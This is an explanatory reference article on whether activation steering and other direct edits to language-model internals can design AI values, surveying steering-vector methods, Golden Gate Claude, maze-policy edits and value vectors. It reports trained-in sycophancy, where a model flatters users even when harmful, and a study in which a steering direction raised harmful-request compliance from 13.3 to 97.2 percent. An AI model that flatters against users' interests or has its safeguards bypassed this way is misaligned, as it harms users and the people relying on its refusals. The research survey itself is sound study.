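# Direct edits to model internals as a test of whether AI values can be designed

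## Design, selection and what an edit would have to show

A direct edit is a change that a developer makes to the numbers inside an AI model, rather than one produced by further training on the behaviour the developer wants. Researchers have edited language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out where a model stores a fact, to correct mistakes, and to make a model more honest or less flattering. At present, developers shape a model's values, so far as it has any, mostly by training it and looking at how it behaves. If they could instead put a value in place by editing the model, knowing what each change would do, they would be designing its values roughly as engineers design a bridge. Whether existing edits come near that depends on what happens inside a model and on what "design" and "value" mean.

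### Inside a language model

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations on two sets of numbers. The weights, also called parameters, stay the same whatever text the model receives and determine how it will respond. The activations are temporary numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular text.

*A Full Description of an LLM*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes how Llama 3.1 405B works. Meta has published the model's 405 billion weights. The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a dictionary that supplies a vector (a list) of 16,384 numbers. The dictionary alone contains about 2.1 billion weights. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore produces about 16.4 million activations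 before any further computation.

Those vectors pass through 126 layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information from one token to another, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector it receives. It adds its result to it, so that at any point

running vector = the token's starting vector + everything the layers so far have added.

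In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and whatever a layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them removes it. A person who adds their own vector is therefore using the same channel as the layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability that each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary comes next.

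### How training sets the weights

Researchers have no idea how to choose a good set of weights in advance, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains. They start with random ones, have the model predict the next word of a great many texts, and let an algorithm nudge the weights after each attempt. The algorithm is gradient descent, and its rule fits on one line:

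new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the error

The error is a single number that measures how far the model's outputs fell short of the right ones. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient entry is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the update subtracts 0.01 × 2 from the weight, lowering it to 0.48. If the entry were −2, the weight would rise to 0.52. Training updates all 405 billion of Llama's weights this way at once, then repeats the process for the next batch of text. Meta trained Llama on 15.6 trillion tokens, which by Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate took about 38 septillion computations (38 followed by 24 zeros). Developers usually then train the model further, using a score based on something other than the next word, such as whether human raters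 liked an answer.

The rule does not refer to what a weight does or represents. A developer can read every weight afterwards and still be unable to predict how the model will answer a new question.

### Selection and design

Selection here means keeping or strengthening whatever internal structure scores well on observed behaviour. A dog breeder who keeps the calmest puppies of each litter is selecting, and she doesn't need to know anything about dogs' brains. Design means choosing internal structure because you understand in advance how it will produce the function you want. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have fully explained what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence what changing one would do.

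In a looser sense of the word "design", intention is enough. *Engineering is evolution* (Castle, Stock and Gorochowski, 2024), a paper on engineering living cells, places all design methods on one spectrum with evolution, according to how many candidates a method tests at once and how many rounds it runs. Blind trial and error is at one extreme. At the other is an imaginary "oracle" that knows the system so completely that its first and only attempt is perfect. On their account, natural selection lacks intent, but a bioengineer who sets up an artificial evolution can introduce intent indirectly by controlling what varies and what survives. By that standard, AI developers already design their models' values, since they choose the training data and the measure of error. This is a fair use of the word, but it would make the question about edits trivial, because anything a developer did on purpose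 would count as design. The narrower definition also requires an understanding of the model's internals, and since that understanding comes in degrees, the idea of a spectrum is still useful.

Gradient descent fits neither definition neatly. Natural selection depends on chance mutations, whereas gradient descent computes which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize this difference in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. Under natural selection, all the information for building a human had to fit into 3 billion DNA bases, around 750 megabytes, while gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters directly. Yet they class both as optimizers that "blindly adjust inner parameters to produce a required outward behavior". The word "blindly" needs some care, because the computation runs back through the whole network and depends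 on its structure. But gradient descent lowers only the error on outputs. If two quite different internal arrangements would give the same outputs on the training data, they have the same error, and nothing in the rule favors the one a developer would have picked.

Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that gradient descent is a form of selection. He proposes three conditions for cumulative selection, none of which requires a population or reproduction: the features of a system vary, some states last longer than others, and how long a state lasts resembles how long its recent predecessors lasted. He argues that gradient descent meets them because random samples of data perturb the weights, weights close to a good solution move less, and a small step size prevents large jumps. He grants that the gradient biases the variation, but replies that selective breeding does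 too. He also says he included neural networks mostly to stimulate ideas, so the argument shouldn't carry too much weight.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) instead locates the variation in the random weights a network starts with, which training thins out and never replenishes. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) gives a similar account. This view is hard to reconcile with Arthur's, since he does not count a process as cumulative selection if it only filters a fixed stock, like gravel falling through finer and finer sieves. In the comments on *Optimisation selective versus predictive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter doubts that gradient descent is selection of any kind, since it has no pool of candidates and rejects nothing. Another replies that it selects among all the small steps available at each moment.

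These accounts differ on where variants come from. For values, the criterion of success matters more. In every account that criterion is the error in the network's output, or a similar score, so gradient descent belongs with selection in that respect.

### "Grown, not crafted"

Direct edits are interesting because of Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis that AIs are grown rather than crafted. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out their larger argument, that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Their second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 2* contrasts AIs with traditional handcrafted software. In *Why does gradient descent matter?* they say that the readable code people write is the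 machinery that grows the AI, and that the AI itself is the mass of numbers that comes out. When developers demand a new ability, the solution they get is "not something an engineer chose with purpose".

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare how AI gets its values to how squirrels came to hide nuts. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters, so natural selection gave squirrels an urge to hide nuts rather than a desire for descendants that leads them to store food, though the behaviour would have looked much the same. Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar happened when training rewarded chatbots for flattering users. Developers wanted a model that helps people and might praise them when praise helps. They seem to have got a model with a basic drive to flatter, which does harm when the user is sliding into psychosis. The training data could not have determined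 which drive the model acquired, because doing what is helpful and doing what makes people say you are helpful fit the data equally well. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore conclude that humans making AI play the role of natural selection rather than that of an engineer.

Martin Wattenberg of Harvard used a similar image when speaking to Quanta Magazine, comparing the work to raising a tomato plant without knowing how the plant works. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott treats the phrase as a metaphor, with the strengths and weaknesses of any metaphor.

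Direct edits look like at least the start of a counterexample, and Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case themselves. Llama 3.1 8B, a small relative of the model described above, answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked at which activations were strong as it answered. They found several that they had linked to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed the ones for dates and verses, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky recalls applauding hard, but he also observes that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program, and that knowing roughly what millions of activations relate to is different from knowing everything about one of them. The case concerns arithmetic, so it shows nothing directly about values. It does show that people can change a model's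 answer by finding a reason for it inside the model, which training never requires them to do.

Direct edits come in three kinds. Activation steering changes the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a fixed steering vector meant to represent a trait or concept. Weight editing computes a targeted change to the trained weights and applies it permanently. A hand-built component is a part of a network whose weights someone sets according to a specification instead of training them.

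### What counts as a value

Here, a value is a stable disposition to favour some outcomes over others, which shows in trade-offs and in the choice of means across varied situations. A model can have a value in this sense without feeling anything. To show that it values honesty, a model would have to give true answers where false ones would please the user more, whether the subject was sums, medical advice or a job reference. It would also have to reject deception as a way to reach its other goals. A model could write a lot about honesty (a topic), write bluntly (a style), correctly report that perjury is a crime (a fact) and once admit that it got a sum wrong (a single behaviour), yet still deceive people whenever deception earned a better rating.

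Some would call this definition too generous. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) allows current AI systems only "acquired preferences", because natural selection never shaped them to survive and reproduce, and because they lack an animal's bodily basis for values that are persistent, flexible and binding outside interactions with users. Persistence and flexibility are good marks of a value, and the definition above keeps both. It does not require a biological origin, because a model would then have no values for developers to design or select, and the question would be settled before anyone had looked at an edit.

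### Four questions to put to an edit

None of the works discussed so far offers a test for when an edit amounts to designing a value. The following four questions are this reference's own yardstick, derived from the definitions above:

1. Did the developer specify the target in advance?
2. Did the developer foresee the effect from an understanding of the mechanism?
3. Does the effect hold across new situations?
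4. How much does the edit borrow from trained representations, the patterns of activations that training had already made to stand for something?

Design means choosing a structure for a purpose, so the purpose has to come first. An effect that somebody finds by accident and names afterwards is not design. But having a target is little evidence of design, because selection can have one too. Arthur borrows an example from Richard Dawkins, a lock with 23 letter wheels and one correct phrase. A person who guesses a whole new combination every second would need about 10<sup>25</sup> years to open it. A person who spins the wheels at random, but leaves alone each wheel that lands on its correct letter, would need about ten minutes. Both methods have the same exact target, and the quick one is still selection, because it uses no knowledge of the lock beyond which wheels already match.

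Foresight separates design from selection, and it is also the hardest thing to establish from the outside. De Lorenzo (2018), in *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology*, points out that random exploration and rational design can arrive at the same solutions. So an edit that works may have come from understanding or from trying two hundred edits and keeping the best. Castle and colleagues' spectrum suggests counting how many candidates the researchers tested, and over how many rounds, before they had one they liked. Even when a first attempt succeeds, the expected result doesn't by itself confirm the explanation that led researchers to expect it. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers may have strong evidence that a model stores a concept in one place, and yet be able to alter its knowledge of that concept by editing a different place. In other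 experiments, researchers switched off one part of a model and found that other parts took over its function.

Testing whether an edit's effect holds in new situations helps show whether the edit produced a value, more than whether that value was designed. A disposition that disappears when the conversation changes subject is not a value in the sense given above, however well its maker understood it. Selection can also produce dispositions that generalise. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, writes that the solutions natural selection finds may be tuned to past challenges and fail when the environment changes, or may capture the general structure of a problem and carry over. According to *Optimisation selective versus predictive*, observers tend to assume that a selected system generalises more cleanly than it does. An edit that acts on selected structure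 could likewise fail to generalise, so there is reason to test it on cases very different from the examples its makers used.

The remaining issue is how much an edit depends on earlier training, and people disagree about whether this dependence should count against the edit at all. A steering vector may represent honesty only because gradient descent had already formed a pattern for honesty in the model, in which case the developer strengthened content that selection had produced. But engineers have always worked with materials they did not make. Heavy dependence on training therefore needs to be measured in each case and does not yet count against the edit.

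## How activation steering works and where its directions come from

Activation steering doesn't change the weights, so a developer can undo it by no longer adding the vector. Tracing the vector from the examples that produce it to the layers that process it helps show how much the edit depends on earlier training.

### From examples to a vector

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, explains the usual method with a question that offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. A developer who wants a vector for short-sightedness makes two copies of the question, one ending with the letter for taking the 10 dollars and the other with the letter for waiting. She runs both through the model and records the residual stream at the answer letter, at one chosen layer. Since the copies differ only in that letter, the difference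 between the two recordings should capture how the model represents the impatient choice. It also captures the difference between an A and a B, which is one reason to repeat the procedure with many questions. Braun used 250 for each behaviour.

The steering vector is the difference between two averages:

v = mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻

Here h⁺ stands for the activations from examples that show the trait, and h⁻ for those from examples that don't. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. When the model later works on a new question, the software replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

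h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. At α = 0 nothing changes, and a negative α pushes the model away from the trait. Braun applied this to Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in its residual stream, adding the vector at layer 13 each time the model generated a token.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that the residual stream held only two numbers. Later layers read flattery from the first number and something unrelated, say how formal the wording is, from the second. Two flattering examples give the activations (2,1) and (3,1), which average to (2.5,1). Two unflattering ones give (0,1) and (1,3), which average to (0.5,2). So

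v = (2.5,1) − (0.5,2) = (2,−1)

Now the developer gives the model a new question, and the activation at that layer is (1,1). Steering with α = 1 changes this to (1,1) + (2,−1) = (3,0). This raises flattery from 1 to 3, as the developer wanted, but it also unintentionally lowers formality from 1 to 0.

The unwanted −1 got into the vector because one unflattering example happened to be very formal. More examples would average out an accident like that, but not a real tendency for unflattering texts to be more formal. A smaller α doesn't separate the two effects either, since α = 0.5 gives (2,0.5), which halves both. In a real model, the developer has thousands of unlabeled numbers and can't simply find the −1 and delete it. Measuring how much damage such off-target effects do in practice requires experiments on reliability.

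### Other ways of finding a direction

Averaging over many pairs improved on earlier practice. Turner and colleagues (2023) used a single pair of prompts, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. In the toy example, a single pair could have given (2,0), with no unwanted effect, or (2,−2), with twice the unwanted effect of the average, depending on which pair the developer picked. Rimsky and colleagues (2024) averaged over many pairs and called the method contrastive activation addition. They tested it on traits including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Most of the studies below use their version.

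Sparse autoencoders start from the other end, without a trait in mind. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Roughly,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where the d's are the dictionary's directions, called features, and most of the f's are zero for any particular activation. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is strong and give it a name. To steer with it, they add more of its direction, which is how Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration model fixated on a bridge. The developer can specify a target in advance only if the dictionary happens to contain it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that these dictionaries can have unpredictable gaps and that naming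 a feature is sometimes difficult. Features can also control where another vector goes. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a vector for switching languages that the software adds only at tokens where features for the language it is replacing are active, so that text in other languages stays undisturbed.

A developer can also use gradient descent to find the vector while keeping the model's weights fixed. If the error measures the behaviour she wants, this is training with very few parameters, and it falls outside the definition of a direct edit. *Dreaming Vectors*, an informal project of about 20 hours posted on LessWrong, used a less direct target: the answers of an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It started with random noise and used gradient descent to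 adjust the vector until the oracle was more than 99 percent confident that the model, Gemma 2 9B, was thinking about birds. When asked for five animals, Gemma normally listed an elephant, a giraffe, a dolphin, a tiger and a penguin. With the vector added, it listed a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren.

The project then penalized any vector that changed the model's final-layer activations on neutral prompts. The oracle still detected birds with the new vector, but the model went back to dogs and cats, and even a push more than three times as strong only made it incoherent. So a direction can look like a concept to a tool that reads activations without having the corresponding effect on behaviour. The bird case was the only one that worked reliably. A vector for sycophancy produced flattering answers in perhaps 30 percent of attempts, and one for a desire for power gave only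 a faint signal, so the project provides counterexamples rather than general rates.

### Editing a description of an activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work mainly at Anthropic, let a developer write the edit in English. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models trained together. A verbalizer turns an activation into a written description, and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. In the versions they evaluated, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the originals. A developer can then take a description, change some words in it, and compute

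v = activation rebuilt from the edited text − activation rebuilt from the original text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this on a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese, then added the resulting vector only at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the verses were garbled.

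Another edit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues comes closer to values. The model's instructions contain a line of code that rewards even numbers, while the user asks for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always answers with an even number, although it always gives an odd one without the line of code. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded. They averaged the vectors from five descriptions and added the result at a single token, the bracket that closes the code. Odd answers became much more frequent, and a random vector had a smaller effect. The edit only replaced reward with penalty, so a simple boost to the words in the new text can't explain the increase in odd answers.

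Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that they changed the model's belief about what earns a reward. If they are right, the model's disposition to pursue reward, which is the part that resembles a value, did not change. The model answered differently because its belief had changed, just as a greedy investor might stop buying a stock after hearing bad news about the company.

Editing a description is one of the best ways to specify a target in advance, because the developer writes down exactly what she wants changed. But it gives her less foresight than this suggests, because the descriptions contain false claims at a substantial rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for themes. Both halves of the tool were also produced by training, starting as copies of the model they describe.

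### What the vector takes from training

A mean-difference vector is computed entirely from activations that the trained model produced. The developer chooses the examples, the layer and the strength. The vector's effect depends on the later layers, whose weights also came from training. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for instance, adds its vector at layer 40 so that the remaining half of the network can act on it.

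Sadeghi and Becker's experiments suggest that a vector needs more than information about a trait to steer well. Researchers often look for a concept with a probe, which scores each activation by how far it lies along some direction. Sadeghi and Becker asked whether the direction that detects a concept best also steers best. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion weights, using a series of directions that ran from the mean difference to one adjusted for how widely examples of the same class spread out. They measured a detector's accuracy as the chance that it scores a random example with the concept above a random one without it. The best detectors reached 96 to 98 percent, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the mean difference. For truthfulness, however, directions near the best detector had only 21 to 64 percent of the mean difference's steering effect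 when both disturbed unrelated text equally. For sentiment, the best detectors steered about as well as the mean difference, so the size of the gap depends on the concept.

A direction that detects a property well can steer poorly, probably because a good detector tilts away from dimensions in which examples vary for other reasons. The tilt makes the detector's scores less noisy, but part of a push along that direction then produces changes that hardly affect the model's answer. A developer who finds a direction that identifies honest text with near-perfect accuracy still has to test whether it steers the model.

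Sadeghi and Becker also steered the models toward saying "I don't know", which bears more directly on honesty. They asked each model the same trivia question several times and sorted its wrong answers by how often it repeated them. Where the model kept changing its answer, the steering vector raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points. Where the model gave the same wrong answer nearly every time, the rise was only 2 to 5 points. Random pushes of the same size, once strong enough, also moved the unstable answers more than the stable ones, though by much less. The vector seldom produced a correct answer that the model had failed to give before, and random pushes did so about as often. This suggests that the vector changed answers that the model was already close to changing. Its effect depended on how firmly the model held each answer after training, which the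 developer had not set.

If steering depends on what training has built, it should fail on a model with too little training. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on copies of a model called CrystalCoder saved at successive points in its training. The researchers gave each copy a little extra training on dialogue and computed fresh vectors for six emotions. They used the principal component, the direction along which the differences between examples vary most, instead of the plain average. ChatGPT then rated how emotional the steered answers were. The anger vector had no notable effect until about 68 percent of the training steps were complete, then its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable early, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later and still gave inconclusive results at the end of training.

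The model could express anger when a prompt called for it before steering could produce anger, so the ability to show a trait is not enough for steering to work. She and colleagues suggest that the model must also represent the trait in a form that a single straight direction can separate from its absence, and they found that this separation grew during training. The 68 percent figure should not be applied to honesty or ambition, because emotional tone is closer to style than to value and the detailed timings come from one model. The order matters more here, because training had to form a usable direction before a developer could use it.

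### Moving a vector to another model

A steering vector made in one model doesn't work unchanged in another. The two residual streams may differ in length, and even when they match, the same position may not mean the same thing in both. Sadeghi and Becker therefore ran 12,800 neutral texts through pairs of models and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They passed each steering vector through the map and added the result to the second model. In the 12 combinations they tried, the mapped vector had between 44 and 93 percent of the effect of a vector made in the second model. Part of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral ones.

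Other results are similarly mixed. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved vectors into an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from smaller models in the same family, and in most cases they showed trends similar to the original vector's. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), vectors that make a model reply in a certain language transferred well for some languages and poorly for others, and vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) reports that Cao and colleagues (2024) transferred vectors within a model family, especially for power-seeking, which is closer to a value than a reply language is.

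A vector that transfers successfully still depends on training. Sadeghi and Becker built their maps without labelled examples of truthfulness, so a mapped vector could work only to the extent that both models already encoded truthfulness along directions the map matched. Transfer also suggests that separately trained models develop partly similar representations. This is useful to developers because what they learn about a direction in one model gives them some idea of what its counterpart will do in another.

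### Predicting whether a vector will steer

Some traits are much easier to steer than others, and researchers can partly predict which ones before testing the vectors on behaviour. Braun ranked 36 behaviours, including willingness to manipulate people, by how well their vectors worked on multiple-choice questions. Each vector is the average of the activation differences between pairs of positive and negative examples, and he used cosine similarity to compare it with the difference from each pair. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. For the six most steerable behaviours, the individual differences largely agreed with the average. For the six least steerable, they scattered, and some were at right angles to it. Steerability had a statistically significant correlation with this agreement, and also with how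 cleanly the positive and negative activations separated along the vector.

Braun's explanation is that steering applies the same shift to every input. This is a good approximation if the model represents a trait along one consistent direction, but if the direction changes from question to question, the average direction may not fit any of the questions well.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They used 38 sets of multiple-choice questions, 26 about a model's persona, five about truthfulness and seven about safety. Half of each set went into making the vector and the other half into testing it. They defined steerability as a slope: how fast the model's preference for the answer that shows the trait, over the one that does not, rises as α increases. They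 then compared it with several measurements on the example activations. The most successful was a signal-to-noise ratio,

signal-to-noise ratio = (length of v)² ÷ (total variance of h⁺ + total variance of h⁻)

In the toy example, the squared length of (2,−1) is 2² + 1² = 5. The variances add up to 0.25 for the flattering examples and 1.25 for the unflattering ones, so the ratio is 5 ÷ 1.5, or about 3.3. Braun had studied the agreement between the vector and the individual pairs, which ranked a close second. In the toy example, the two pairs differ by (2,0) and (2,−2), whose cosine similarities with v are 0.89 and 0.95, an average of 0.92.

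The table gives the correlation between each measurement and steerability. Bhattarai and Alhanai also pooled the models and recalculated the correlations after removing differences between question sets, and again after removing differences between layers.

| Measurement | Range across six models | Pooled, question sets controlled | Pooled, layers controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69–0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
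| Agreement with individual pairs | 0.63–0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity (how few random dimensions keep the two classes apart) | 0.47–0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension (how many independent ways the differences vary) | 0.16–0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

When data from all six models were pooled without controls, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76. The ratio therefore accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability (0.76 squared), which is a good result for such a simple formula but leaves much unexplained.

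To find out what the ratio detects, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in which they had planted the true direction of a trait among many other features. The ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the computed vector matched the planted direction, and only −0.33 with how many other features were active at once. This suggests that a high ratio is a sign that averaging has recovered the right direction. However, a real model, unlike the artificial data, may have no single direction for a trait such as honesty. Bhattarai and Alhanai also caution that their results are correlations and that an unknown third factor could cause both good separation and good steering.

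Another of Braun's experiments supports this caution. He made vectors for the same behaviours from seven styles of prompt, some with explicit instructions to show or avoid the trait and some with worked examples. Instructions and worked examples made the individual differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors did not steer better, and no style clearly beat the others. When prompts included instructions, the differences presumably agreed partly because every positive prompt carried much the same one. Agreement is therefore informative for comparing behaviours under one style of prompt, but a developer can't improve a vector just by raising agreement.

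*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, reports that vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt styles had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Some were almost at right angles, yet they had similar average effects. Similarly, nearly all the fitted vectors in *Dreaming Vectors* had a cosine similarity below 0.05 with the mean-difference vector for the same concept. These results make it hard to treat a steering vector as the place where a model stores a trait. A developer can measure the geometry and predict, with fair success, that adding a vector will shift the model's answers, without knowing what the later layers do with it or why a quite different vector would have worked as well.

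## Whether steering changes a value or only its expression

When a vector shifts a model's answers, the shift alone doesn't show what has changed. A model steered with a thrift vector built from quiz questions about saving money might only praise thrift at every opportunity. If its values had changed, it would also book the cheaper hotel when the more expensive one was nicer, look into repairing a broken printer before ordering a new one, and save computing time when it wrote code. Even these decisions could come from a changed belief, as with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' edit about odd and even numbers. The model might, for instance, believe that the user is poor.

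### An edited goal in a maze

The clearest case of an edited goal comes from a network that doesn't use language. Mini, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a small network that steers a mouse through pictures of mazes towards a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze, so the network learned to head for that corner as well as for cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, these two tendencies conflict, and an observer can see which is stronger from where the mouse goes.

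The researchers made a "cheese vector" by taking the network's activations in a maze with cheese and subtracting its activations in the same maze without it. When they subtracted this vector while the network was running, the mouse ignored the cheese. Adding another vector, made for the top-right corner, drew the mouse there, and applying both edits at once combined their effects. The edits changed where the mouse was going, but neither vector contained a route. The network still found a way through the maze using what it had learned in training.

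The other edit drew the mouse to a square the researchers chose. Some of the network's channels, which are grids of activations laid out roughly like the maze, respond to the position of the cheese. Mini, Turner and colleagues removed the cheese from 100 mazes and altered the activations in these channels to mark the chosen square instead. The calculated probability that the network would take the mouse there fell as the square got further from the path to the top-right corner. Changing several channels worked better than changing one, which suggests that the network spreads its goal over many circuits and that editing only one leaves the others steering the mouse as before.

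It is less clear that either edit changed what the network favours. The cheese vector is the difference between the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, so subtracting it may simply hide the cheese from the later layers and leave the preference for cheese intact. Marking a square in the cheese channels may likewise make the network detect cheese that isn't there. The distinction may be meaningless for a network that only runs mazes, but it would matter a great deal for a language model. A model that passed up bribes only because it didn't notice them would presumably accept one that somebody pointed out to it.

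### Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active at mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024, it let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration version with that feature turned up, for 24 hours. The model brought up the bridge in response to many kinds of requests. When someone asked how to spend 10 dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car that longed to cross the bridge in fog. When asked what it imagined it looked like, it was likely to answer that it looked like the bridge.

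The advice about the 10 dollars comes closest to showing a value, since the money could have been spent on something else. But a model that simply couldn't stop talking about the bridge would give the same answer. In none of Anthropic's examples did the model give something up for the bridge's sake or plan to preserve it. In a later post on steering with features, Anthropic wrote that the feature had made the model "talk about" the bridge. The post listed as an open question whether such steering reliably changes behaviour on quantitative tests rather than in a few striking examples.

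### Vectors for human values

Researchers who want to steer values themselves often use the ten values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as benevolence, power, security and stimulation. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, used the list to compare two ways a model can express a value. In what they call intrinsic expression, the model expresses the value without being instructed to. In prompted expression, it does so because of a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You value Stimulation". They collected 26,334 opening questions from real chatbot conversations and had models answer them with and without such prompts. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed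 the value. The researchers then computed one intrinsic and one prompted vector per value from the average activations of each group, mostly in models of 1.5 to 8 billion weights.

Han and colleagues then steered the models with each vector and gave them Schwartz's questionnaire. Each item describes a person and asks how similar the respondent is, on a six-point scale. In another version, the models answered the same items in their own words, and GPT-4o scored the text from 0 to 10. The researchers also tested each vector after removing the part it shared with the other. The table shows the average rise in score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct across the ten values and five languages.

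| Vector added | Questionnaire, six-point scale | Written answers, scored 0–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, shared part removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, shared part removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The prompted vector moved the questionnaire answers by 44 percent of the six-point scale's range. It moved the written answers by about a tenth of their range, and its lead over the intrinsic vector almost disappeared. Part of this difference arises because Han and colleagues chose the layer and strength of the edit to raise the questionnaire score without much damage to general knowledge, so the vectors should do best on the questionnaire.

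The bottom row of the table is more troubling, because the prompted vector kept nearly three quarters of its effect on the questionnaire after the shared part was removed. Han and colleagues noticed that the difference between the prompted and intrinsic vectors pointed in a similar direction for all ten values, and suspected that this common direction was related to obeying instructions. To test this, they averaged the ten differences and added the result to models given harmful requests and a system prompt urging them to comply. On one standard set of these requests, the attacks' success rate rose from 13.3 to 97.2 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 89 percent in Qwen2.5-7B.

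A direction derived partly from benevolence and security made the models much more likely to do harm when told to. A vector built from role-play instructions captures some of the value but also a good deal of the models' tendency to follow instructions, and questionnaire answers can't be used to separate the two. The intrinsic vector more plausibly represents the value, although it too was derived by sorting texts by what they expressed. Han and colleagues also had a judge compare steered and unsteered answers to dilemmas in which two values conflict. Both kinds of vector shifted the answers towards the intended value, which is some evidence that steering affects trade-offs between values, but only in written answers.

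### How far to trust a questionnaire

A questionnaire records a model's stated preferences, meaning what it endorses in the abstract. Its revealed preferences are what it picks in concrete situations, and the two often disagree. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) examined this disagreement in 24 unsteered models. It asked each model to choose between pairs drawn from 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked the values by how often the model chose each one. It then made a second ranking from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas and computed the correlation between the two rankings.

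The result depended heavily on which answers Mahajan and colleagues allowed. When the models had to pick a side, the correlation varied widely, and for Llama-3.1-405B it was about 0.2. When the models could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, that model's correlation rose to about 0.7. The extra options removed comparisons on which a model had no firm view. Depending on the model, 48 to 100 percent of the abstract comparisons got a neutral reply. When the dilemmas allowed neutral replies too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few firm choices were left to rank.

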